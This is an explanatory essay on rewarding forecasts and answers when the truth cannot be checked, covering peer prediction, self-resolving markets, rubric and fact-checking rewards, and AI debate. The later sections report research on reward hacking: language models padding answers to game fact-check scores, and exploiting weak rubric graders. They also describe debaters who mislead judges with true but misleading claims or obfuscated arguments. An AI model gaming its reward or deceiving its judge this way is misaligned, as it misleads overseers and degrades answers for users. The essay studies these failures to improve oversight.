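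Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so part of their score may reflect familiarity rather than skill. The top fifth of the AI experts also consisted of only five people.

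With a disagreement this large, which answer is rewarded depends largely on which group participants are asked to predict. A participant predicting the median chance of extinction from AI should say about 3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters, whatever the participant believes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

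Very small probabilities are another difficulty. With a squared-distance score, the penalty for forecasting 3% when the median is 0.38% is about 0.0007, too little to make anyone think harder. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong".

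By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Because they concern short-run forecasts, they test reciprocal scoring only indirectly, by testing the panels it relies on. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, which supports using a median as the target.

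As with the medical panels, combining judgments didn't remove shared errors. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views about long-term risks were all close to zero. Organisers can therefore use short-run results to remove careless forecasters from a panel, but those results are little help in choosing between a panel that puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and one that puts it at 3%.

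## Self-resolving markets and surrogate scoring rules

Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster does better to leave out information that the other team has missed. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment formulas to remove that incentive. Two of these, both built on peer prediction, are a market that settles on its own last report and a score that corrects for the judge's error rates.

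### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. In their scheme, the organiser uses one person's answer to predict another's and pays according to how good the prediction is, rather than simply paying when the two answers match.

Suppose half the claims on a list are true, and each reporter has a clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the other clues. A reporter whose clue points to yes should expect another reporter's clue to point to yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The organiser uses the Brier score to score a yes as a forecast of 0.68 that the other reporter will say yes, and a no as a forecast of 0.32. If the other reporter is honest, the expected penalty is 0.22 for an honest yes and 0.35 for a false no.

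The method also protects minority answers. If 90% of the claims are true, even a reporter whose clue points to no should expect the other reporter to say yes, so a payment for agreement would reward a false yes. Peer prediction treats a no as a forecast that the other reporter will say yes with probability 0.62, and a yes as a forecast of 0.78. A reporter with a no clue believes the probability is 0.62, so the honest answer scores better.

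Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, describe two obstacles to using the scheme. The organiser must know how common true claims are and how reliable the clues are, and participants can score better under a dishonest arrangement than by reporting honestly. In the first example, if everyone always says yes, the penalty falls to 0.10.

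Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the first obstacle. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The scheme rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of people say yes but the average prediction was 20%, a yes earns a bonus. People can reasonably take their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so they should expect the group to underestimate how common it is. But the original proof requires a very large group, and Kong and Schoenebeck note that honesty may only score as well as other arrangements.

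### How a self-resolving market works

Peer prediction collects separate answers and leaves the organiser to combine them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, which they revised in 2025, combine the answers as they arrive:

1. The organiser announces a starting probability, such as 0.5.
2. Reporters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states a probability once.
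3. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
4. When it ends, the last few reporters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a score that compares their report with the final one.

Write r for a person's report, s for the report just before it and F for the final report. The score is

F × ln(r/s) + (1 − F) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one probability matches another. It equals the average improvement in the logarithmic score if a random draw decided the outcome, with probability F of a yes. A reporter who repeats the previous number scores zero, and one who moves it towards the final report scores more than zero.

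The organiser's costs are limited because, when the scores are added up, each report's contribution as r cancels its contribution as s in the next score. If the market starts at 0.5, the organiser pays at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times the payment per point, plus the flat fees.

### An example with three reporters

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each have a clue that is right 80% of the time, and the market starts at 0.5. Ada's clue points to yes, so she reports 0.8. Ben's clue points to no, which exactly cancels Ada's, so he reports 0.5. Cleo's clue points to yes, so she reports 0.8, and the market ends there. If only the final reporter, Cleo, gets the flat fee, Ada scores 0.19 and Ben scores −0.19. Ben was unlucky, because his expected score when he reported was 0.22, while copying Ada's 0.8 would have scored 0.

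Ada should report 0.8 because that is what she expects Cleo's final report to be on average. The final report will be 0.98 if Ben and Cleo both get yes clues, 0.8 if their clues disagree, and 0.2 if both get no clues. Ada gives these cases probabilities of 52%, 32% and 16%, so the weighted average is exactly 0.8. Cleo's report can stand in for the truth because Cleo learns everything Ada knows and more. The market produces this nested information without anyone having to find a better-informed judge.

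### Misleading the final reporter

Ada can also influence the final report, because Ben and Cleo see her report. Logarithmic scores reward agreement near 0 or 1 more than agreement near 0.5, so she may gain by pushing the others' reports towards 0 or 1.

Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which Ada's evidence can lead her to only two beliefs, 0.49 or 0.99. Suppose she believes 0.49. If she reports that, she barely moves the market from 0.5 and earns almost nothing. If she reports 0.99 instead, and the only later reporter has very weak evidence, that reporter will believe her and also report about 0.99, so Ada scores 0.64 for lying.

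Later evidence can expose the lie. The table shows what Ada can expect if the later reporters have clues that are right 80% of the time:

| Reporters after Ada | Average score for saying 0.99 | Average score for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.16 | 0.00 |

With four later reporters, the final report will end up far from 0.99 often enough that honesty pays better. The last few reporters get a flat fee because too few people report after them for the score to keep them honest.

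The number of later reports needed depends mostly on how informative the evidence is. If everyone's clues are right 80% of the time, then by the paper's formula 21 later reports are enough to keep any misreport from moving the expected final report by more than 0.01. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. To have an average of 20 people in addition to the 21 who get a flat fee, the organiser would end the market with probability 1/41 after each report.

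### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that reporters are rational, care only about their average payment, and start from the same beliefs about how evidence relates to the truth. They must also know all this about each other. Different evidence must lead to different beliefs, so that later reporters can work out from a report what its author saw. Nobody's evidence can be arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong. Given the truth, one person's evidence must not help predict another's.

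The argument depends heavily on the last assumption. If people have independent evidence and enough of them report, the final reporter will be almost certain of the right answer, so scoring against that report is nearly as good as scoring against the outcome. The assumption is plausible when many people each hold a small piece of the answer. It is much less plausible for the vaccine question, because most estimates draw on the same death records, and adding reporters won't correct a mistake they all share.

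Reporters who don't realise that they share evidence will also become too confident. If Ada, Ben and Cleo have all read the same article but treat their clues as independent, they will report 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98, although the article justifies only 0.8.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises further doubts about the assumptions. If the population splits into two camps with different starting beliefs, a final reporter from one camp may ignore everything the other camp said. The paper also questions the assumption that each person takes part only once, and raises concerns about running such a market with open entry. Someone who can join under several names could report early and later confirm that report under another name.

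### Honesty as one equilibrium among several

If the organiser knows how finely the reporters' evidence can vary, they can make the flat-fee group large enough that honesty is strictly best for each person when everyone else is honest. Without that knowledge, Srinivasan and colleagues prove only an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε on average by misreporting if everyone else is honest.

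This limits the gain from a lie but not its size, so someone who cares about a gain of 0.001 may report a number far from their belief to get it. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups that change their behaviour together.

If everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know, no single person can profit by changing it. Srinivasan and colleagues show that repeating it pays zero to every scored reporter except possibly the first, who can gain by moving the starting number. Honest reporters earn more on average, but the model leaves out the effort of finding evidence, which copying avoids.

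Participants could also all swap yes and no, and they would earn as much as they would by reporting honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this too hard to coordinate to matter in practice. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no scheme in a large class can always make honesty pay more than such a swap, because without an outcome the payments can't depend on which label means true.

### Manipulators

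Some people may want to move a forecast for reasons unrelated to the payment. In 2008 Peter McCluskey, who blogs about prediction markets, criticised an earlier proposal to settle markets on their own later price. He argued that a manipulator could push the price to any level, and that other traders would have no reliable reward for pushing it back because no outcome would ever show they were right.

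McCluskey regards the newer design as an important improvement. Nobody knows when the market will end, so a manipulator can't arrange to be last. He estimates that if M of the N traders manipulate in the same direction, they have an M/N chance of distorting the final rewards. With 4 manipulators among 40 traders, that is 10%.

M/N is the chance that a manipulator makes the final report, but earlier manipulators can also mislead an honest final reporter. In the proof, people believe any report that could have come from real evidence. In the three-person example, if Ada's clue points to yes but she reports 0.2, she can expect Cleo's honest final report to average 0.48 instead of 0.8. The lie lowers Ada's average score by about 0.39 points, which may not deter someone with a large outside interest in the result. A manipulator who turns out to be last loses nothing, because the final reporter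 gets the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest two remedies. Averaging several final reports would reduce the effect of any one of them, and an organiser with enough trusted people could have them report last. The second remedy is stronger, but it brings back the need for trusted judges.

McCluskey also questions whether traders will be honest if they are certain that the truth will never be known. He expects the design to work best when evidence will keep accumulating without settling the question. His example is a market in spring 2020 on whether social media sites should suppress claims that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Later traders would probably have given wiser answers, so earlier traders would have had a reason to predict those answers.

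### An experiment with urns

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, tested a market that settles on its own closing price, the simpler kind that McCluskey had criticised. They expected traders to take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing they can all be sure they have in common.

Six participants traded over ten rounds on the share of black balls in a virtual urn. In each round, the researchers randomly assigned three people to a market that paid according to the true share and the other three to a market that paid according to its own closing price. Everyone received the same five random draws, one a minute, and each market closed at an unannounced time one to two minutes after the last draw.

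The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the traditional ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from one round, in which the urn was 28% black and the traditional market closed at 72%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014, and the traditional market was closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the experiment was too small for statistical conclusions. In a follow-up experiment reported in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij again found that the two kinds of market were practically equally accurate.

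The first experiment shows that a self-resolving market can follow the evidence when traders have no reason to do anything else. One participant said it wasn't clear what else to bet on. The instructions may have helped, since they described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability. But traders had no shared prejudice about the urn to exploit and no outside reason to manipulate the price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams recommend testing manipulation next, because even a little of it might break traders' habit of taking the question at face value.

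Lehmann is sceptical of markets that settle on their own price, and compares them to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but Lehmann doesn't count it as a success for self-resolving markets because the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets.

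These markets also differ from the design with random stopping and flat fees, which Lehmann prefers to call sequential peer prediction. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test that design on real people.

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose settling the question by the evidence traders submit, not by a final belief. To decide which of two AI models is better at a task, for example, traders submit test questions with answers. Once enough have arrived, a random draw picks the winner, with better odds for the model that answers more of them correctly. Outsiders can inspect the questions, which they can't do with a belief. But traders may submit only questions that favour their bet, so the design has to keep any one trader's influence small.

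### Correcting for known error rates

A self-resolving market is meant to produce a final verdict so well informed that its errors hardly matter. Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rules instead adjust the score to account for an unreliable verdict.

Let e1 be the chance that the judge says no to a true claim and e0 the chance that the judge says yes to a false one. Let S(r, 1) be the ordinary score for a report r when the claim is true, and S(r, 0) the score when it is false. If the judge says yes, the reporter receives

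[(1 − e0) × S(r, 1) − e1 × S(r, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

If the judge says no, the reporter receives

[(1 − e1) × S(r, 0) − e0 × S(r, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Suppose the claim is true. The judge says yes with probability 1 − e1 and no with probability e1. Weighting the two payments by these probabilities gives

S(r, 1) × [(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1 × e0] / (1 − e0 − e1)
= S(r, 1)

because the S(r, 0) terms cancel and the bracket equals 1 − e0 − e1. The same steps give S(r, 0) for a false claim. On average, the reporter therefore gets exactly the score that the true outcome would have given, so the corrected rule is proper whenever S is.

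Take again the judge who rejects 20% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones. Under the plain Brier score, a reporter who believes 0.7 does best to say 0.59. The corrected penalties are:

| Report | Penalty after a yes | Penalty after a no | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.117 | 0.374 | 0.222 |
| 0.70 | −0.024 | 0.547 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 | −0.219 | 0.924 | 0.250 |

The judge says yes with probability 0.59 and no with probability 0.41, and the honest report now has the lowest expected penalty, 0.21, the same as with a real outcome. Some penalties after a yes are negative because the formula offsets the overly high penalties that reporters get when the judge wrongly rejects a true claim.

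The correction makes individual scores noisier. For a report of 0.7, a real outcome gives a penalty of either 0.09 or 0.49, a gap of 0.40, while the two corrected penalties are 0.57 apart. Measuring a reporter's average score as precisely as with real outcomes takes about 2.4 times as many questions with this judge, and about 120 times as many with a judge who is wrong 45% of the time on both true and false claims.

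### Estimating the error rates from agreement

An organiser who never learns the truth can't count the judge's errors directly, so Liu and Chen estimate them from how often reporters agree. They give each task to three randomly chosen reporters and use another reporter's answer as the verdict. Across many tasks, they count how often one reporter says yes, how often two both say yes and how often all three do.

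Suppose that 60% of claims are true and that reporters have the same 20% and 10% error rates. Then one reporter says yes on 52% of tasks, two both say yes on 38.8%, and all three do on 30.76%. For example, the second figure is

0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.388

From the three frequencies, the organiser can work out that reporters say yes to one kind of claim 80% of the time and to the other kind 10% of the time, and that the first kind makes up 60% of the list. The organiser still needs to find out which kind is true, and can do so by knowing whether most claims on the list are true.

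Each person's correction uses only other people's answers, so nobody can improve their score by distorting the estimates. Liu and Chen prove that, with enough tasks and reporters, honesty is the best strategy whatever strategies the others use, as long as the others' answers remain informative and each person uses the same strategy on every task. They also prove that no scheme without access to the truth can offer the same strict guarantee if people can change strategy between tasks.

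Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human answers for which the truth was known. It worked well on one set of questions about state capitals, where its estimates matched the real error rates of 45% and 22%. On skin lesions, it estimated error rates of 13% and 29%, but the real rates were 29% and 43%. Shared mistakes could explain this, because people fooled by the same lesion agree, and the method counts agreement as evidence of accuracy. With those estimates in the formula, a reporter who believed the probability was 0.9 would have done best by reporting about 0.68.

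A stronger shared cue can defeat the method completely. Suppose everyone says yes to the 60% of claims that have an even number of words. The share of claims that get a yes from any one reporter, from any two, and from all three is then the same, so the method estimates that nobody ever makes a mistake. If everyone simply says yes to every claim, the method detects this and pays nothing.

### When the errors vary

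The correction also depends on the judge having the same error rates on every question. Suppose the judge never rejects a true claim about rich countries but rejects 40% of true claims about poor ones, and accepts 10% of false claims about either. If the list contains as many true claims about rich countries as about poor ones, the judge rejects 20% of true claims overall, and the organiser uses 20% and 10% in the formula.

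A reporter who believes 0.7 then does best by reporting 0.9 for a rich country and 0.5 for a poor one. For rich countries, the correction increases the distortion, because the best report under the plain Brier score would have been 0.73. Using separate error rates for the two groups would solve this, but only if the organiser knows which questions share the same error rates. Reporters who study the judge's errors may notice finer patterns than the organiser does.

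Errors that the reporter can induce cause a different problem. Suppose the reporter writes a one-sided brief, and after reading it the judge rejects only 5% of true claims but accepts 40% of false ones. The judge will accept a claim that the reporter believes with probability 0.7 with probability 0.785. Under the plain Brier score, writing the brief and choosing the best report lowers the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.17. Under the corrected score, which still assumes error rates of 20% and 10%, the best report is 0.98, and the expected penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.02.

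The correction more than doubles the reward for persuasion, because it gives extra weight to each yes on the assumption that the judge rarely says yes by mistake.

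## Splitting a question into parts that can be checked

Correcting for a judge's mistakes requires knowing how often the judge makes them. Decomposition instead gives the judge easier questions, replacing one that nobody can check with smaller ones that somebody can, such as whether a nearer-term event happened or whether a single sentence is true. The judge's answers to these can be very reliable, but someone still has to choose the smaller questions and decide what the answers imply about the original one, and those choices are much harder to check.

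### Indicators for a question about 2100

Forecasters cannot be rewarded today for correctly predicting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, because the outcome is not yet known. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for earlier events that would change forecasters' minds. A conditional tree is a diagram that shows how a forecast of a distant outcome would change after each of several earlier events.

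Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The team turned these into 75 questions with precise rules. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will cut large numbers of people off from money, voting, travel or other basics. An asset freeze affecting 1% of the population for over a year would count.

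Eight superforecasters rated the questions, spending about a minute on each and then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely they would consider extinction if that event happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final question from the answer to the earlier one. A question has a low value if it asks about an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen.

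For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows how much of their uncertainty about extinction the answers would remove on average:

| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics | 3.55% |
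| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI system | 1.59% |
| Best of the ten platform questions | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Even the best indicator would leave about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved.

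The ratings also depend on who gives them. All eight superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. They found questions about concrete harms most informative, while a group of more worried experts also valued questions about whether developers had made AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researchers had asked colleagues who knew the worried experts well to predict which questions those experts would find informative, but the experts rated the predicted questions no higher than the others.

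### The number that nobody scores

Suppose the final question, U, is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The indicator, C, is whether an AI system will cause a serious accident by 2030. A forecaster gives C a probability of 0.4, and gives U a probability of 0.3 if C happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. The overall probability of U is then

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15

If the accident happens, the forecaster receives a Brier penalty of 0.36 for the 0.4. The 0.3 receives no score, because nobody yet knows whether the catastrophe will happen.

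A second forecaster also gives C a probability of 0.4, but thinks an accident would frighten governments into acting in time. This forecaster gives U a probability of 0.03 after an accident and 0.23 without one, which again makes 0.15 overall. The two forecasters will receive identical scores whatever happens by 2030, even though the first thinks an accident would make U more likely and the second thinks it would make U less likely. An organiser can reward both for predicting whether an accident happens, but not for being right about how an accident would affect the chance of U.

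The value of information depends on the same unscored numbers. If uncertainty means the expected Brier penalty, the first forecaster starts with 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275, and expects it to fall to 0.1125 on learning whether C happened, so the indicator removes about 12% of the uncertainty. A forecaster who thought accidents had nothing to do with catastrophes would calculate 0%. A high value shows that an event would change forecasters' minds, but doesn't show whether they would be right to change them. The researchers offered interviewees $1,000 for coming up with one of the most valuable questions, so the prize depended on other people's opinions.

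McCaslin and colleagues suggest a partial test. When indicators start to resolve in 2030, researchers can check whether forecasters changed their minds as they had said they would. Someone who said 0.3 might reasonably give a different number after an accident, because other things will have happened too, but such differences should average out over many indicators. The test could expose careless answers, but it can't show whether 0.3 was right. If forecasters were rewarded for passing it, they could pass by repeating their old number.

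Using several indicators leaves more forecasts unscored. The researchers asked the superforecasters about four indicators together, which have 16 possible combinations of yes and no answers, each with its own probability of extinction. Only one combination can occur, so the forecasts for the other 15 can't be scored. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of ten questions based on the study, links four indicators to the extinction question and runs until July 2100.

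The exercise can still make a disagreement easier to discuss. Without it, the two forecasters who both say 0.15 would not know that they disagree about accidents.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

An organiser can immediately check whether some of the unscored forecasts are consistent with each other. To be consistent, a forecaster who gives C a probability of 0.4, and U a probability of 0.3 if C happens, must give a probability of 0.12 that both happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten such checks for AI systems in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

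They measure inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. For a question with forecast a and its exact opposite with forecast b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6, and the researchers count 0.01 or more as a failure.

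The researchers ran the checks on a range of AI forecasters from 2024, using questions from forecasting platforms and others generated from news articles. They then compared inconsistency with the Brier penalties the forecasters received once the answers were known. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency tracked inaccuracy perfectly:

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
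| The chance of both C and U equals the chance of C times the chance of U given C | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A question and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of U equals the weighted average of its chances with and without C | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The third check is the sum that gave 0.15 in the accident example, and failing it was only weakly related to inaccuracy. On an alternative measure of inconsistency, the correlations for this check were 0.77 and 0.06. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall pattern to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier penalties, at 0.55 and 0.38.

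These correlations come from forecasters that nobody had rewarded for consistency. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. The researchers also built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. It improved consistency on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. The researchers warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better.

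The checks can therefore help compare forecasters before the answers arrive, and the researchers released 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028. They are much less suitable for setting rewards, because they rule out some sets of probabilities but leave infinitely many that are equally consistent. Both forecasters in the accident example pass every check, and so would a third who doubled the first one's probabilities for U to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.30.

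### Checking an answer claim by claim

AI developers use decomposition to reward long written answers, which have no single outcome to compare them with. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small language model with a fact-checking method called VeriScore:

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer.
2. A program searches the web for evidence on each claim.
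3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The share and number of supported claims help to determine the reward.

Let T be the number of claims and F the number that the evidence supports. Let W be 1 if an AI judge prefers the whole answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × W

where λ and μ set the weight on detail and on overall quality. The researchers tried several weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. A separate AI judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model:

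| What the reward includes | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model that did best on fact-checking gave the worst answers overall, adding general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Comparing answers with a reference answer reduced this padding, but it brings back the need to judge the answer as a whole.

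Padding an answer can raise its score under this formula. An answer with eight supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 8/11, or 0.73, on the first term. Removing the two unsupported claims raises that to 8/9, or 0.89. Keeping them and adding ten true but irrelevant facts raises it to 18/21, or 0.86.

Nobody compared these verdicts with experts' judgments. Chen and colleagues say human checking was too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer. They used different models for training and final testing, but both ran versions of VeriScore, so a weakness in VeriScore could have raised both the reward and the measured improvement. The program searches for web pages and counts a claim as supported if those pages support it, so a model can earn credit for repeating a popular mistake.

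### A misleading answer made of true claims

Suppose a model has to say whether COVID-19 vaccination prevented more than 10 million deaths in its first year. It cites Watson and colleagues' two estimates, 14.4 million and 19.8 million, gives the number of countries they covered, and concludes that the answer is almost certainly yes.

All three facts are correct, so they score 3/4 on the first term of the reward. Mentioning the much lower estimate by Ioannidis and colleagues would raise the score to 4/5, but so would mentioning any other true fact, such as the year of publication. The model therefore has no special reason to include the fact that most weakens its conclusion.

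The step from the three facts to "almost certainly" may also go unchecked. If the extraction model doesn't treat that step as a separate claim, the step gets no score. If the model does, the fact-checker has to answer the original question about vaccine deaths, which splitting up the answer was meant to avoid.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (2025)* adds a checklist of facts that a good answer should cover, because a fact-checker checks only the claims a model makes and so misses omissions. The checklist relies on verified knowledge that the original model had already expressed, so it does little to prevent the omission of facts that model never mentioned.

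Another approach penalises each mistake much more heavily. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills (2025)* describes a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the documents it retrieves, and 0 if it finds any. Padding an answer therefore can't raise the reward and might lower it. But the model also has more incentive to leave out a doubtful fact, even when the reader needs it, and a claim that the documents don't discuss isn't penalised. The training method limits this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

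### Rubrics and their weights

A rubric lists what a good answer should include and avoid, which lets an organiser specify the important facts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each medical or science question. A second model graded the answers. In one version, it marked each item as satisfied or not, and the reward was the weight of the satisfied items as a share of the total weight. Essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items for avoiding a listed mistake 0.9.

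These weights can change which answer scores higher. An answer that covers four optional points but misses an essential one scores 1.2, while an answer that covers only the essential one scores 1. Someone has to choose the weights, and no outcome will show whether they were right. In the version that worked best, the grading model read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade, so the weighting became part of its judgment.

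The researchers tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| How the grading model judged answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

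Rubrics clearly helped, and human-written rubrics did no better than AI-written ones based on a good reference answer. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it could miss the same kinds of faults as the training reward. On a multiple-choice science test, where the answers are known, rubrics improved scores by up to 7% relative to grading without them.

### What models learn from a rubric

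Some of the same researchers then studied how models exploit rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with either a weak or a strong AI grader and checked the results with a panel of three more capable models from different developers. Each panel member's agreement with human graders in medicine and science was about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, similar to the agreement among human graders.

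Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited about 10% of the medical rubric items, according to the panel's majority. Such errors were far more common among the items it began to credit during training. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A grader's error rate on ordinary answers can therefore be much lower than its error rate on answers from a model trained on its grades.

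The grader's mistakes were often simple. Across all the training runs, about a third of the wrongly credited answers met only one of an item's two requirements. Others only implied the required point, or discussed the right topic without making the claim.

A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. After training in medicine with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. When it judged without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The table shows how the panel's ratings without rubrics changed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

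| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models (2026)* gives the example "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". A model can satisfy many such items by writing more. If the longer answer also recommends a wrong dose, it loses no points unless an item covers the dose, and rubric writers can't list every possible mistake the way they can list the facts they want.

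Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They trained each version only once, and the judgments without rubrics also came from AI models, which may share blind spots. Experts would have to read the answers to determine how much worse they were.

*Rubric Dropout (2026)* describes how leaving out a random selection of rubric items at each training step can make the rubric harder to exploit, since the model never trains on exactly the same list twice. But leaving items out can't create a penalty for a mistake that no item mentions. *RubricArmor (2026)* instead proposes finding and repairing the rubric's defects before training starts.

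### Ten steps that are each probably right

An organiser who wants to check the reasoning as well as the facts can split an argument into steps. But small error rates add up quickly. If a judge assesses each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of assessing all ten steps correctly is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

For a hundred steps, the chance is 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of getting all ten steps right, the judge would need to be right about each one 99.5% of the time.

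AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way to avoid checking every step. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other picks the one that seems weakest. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. In a debate about a long computer program, for example, the judge might only have to look up which version of a software library the program uses. This saves a lot of work, as long as the honest debater can find the mistake in the other's argument.

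*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes lessons from debates between people about physics problems. Several of the debaters' tricks had simple remedies. A debater could make only true claims that together gave a false impression, so Barnes and Christiano let opponents dispute whether the claims supported the answer. They also found that rewarding only the winner encouraged overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who says 98% almost every time the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano fixed this with a proper scoring rule.

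They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false answer in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of smaller primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could tell which could also factor the number. Dividing the range into smaller pieces doesn't help, because almost every piece really contains no factor.

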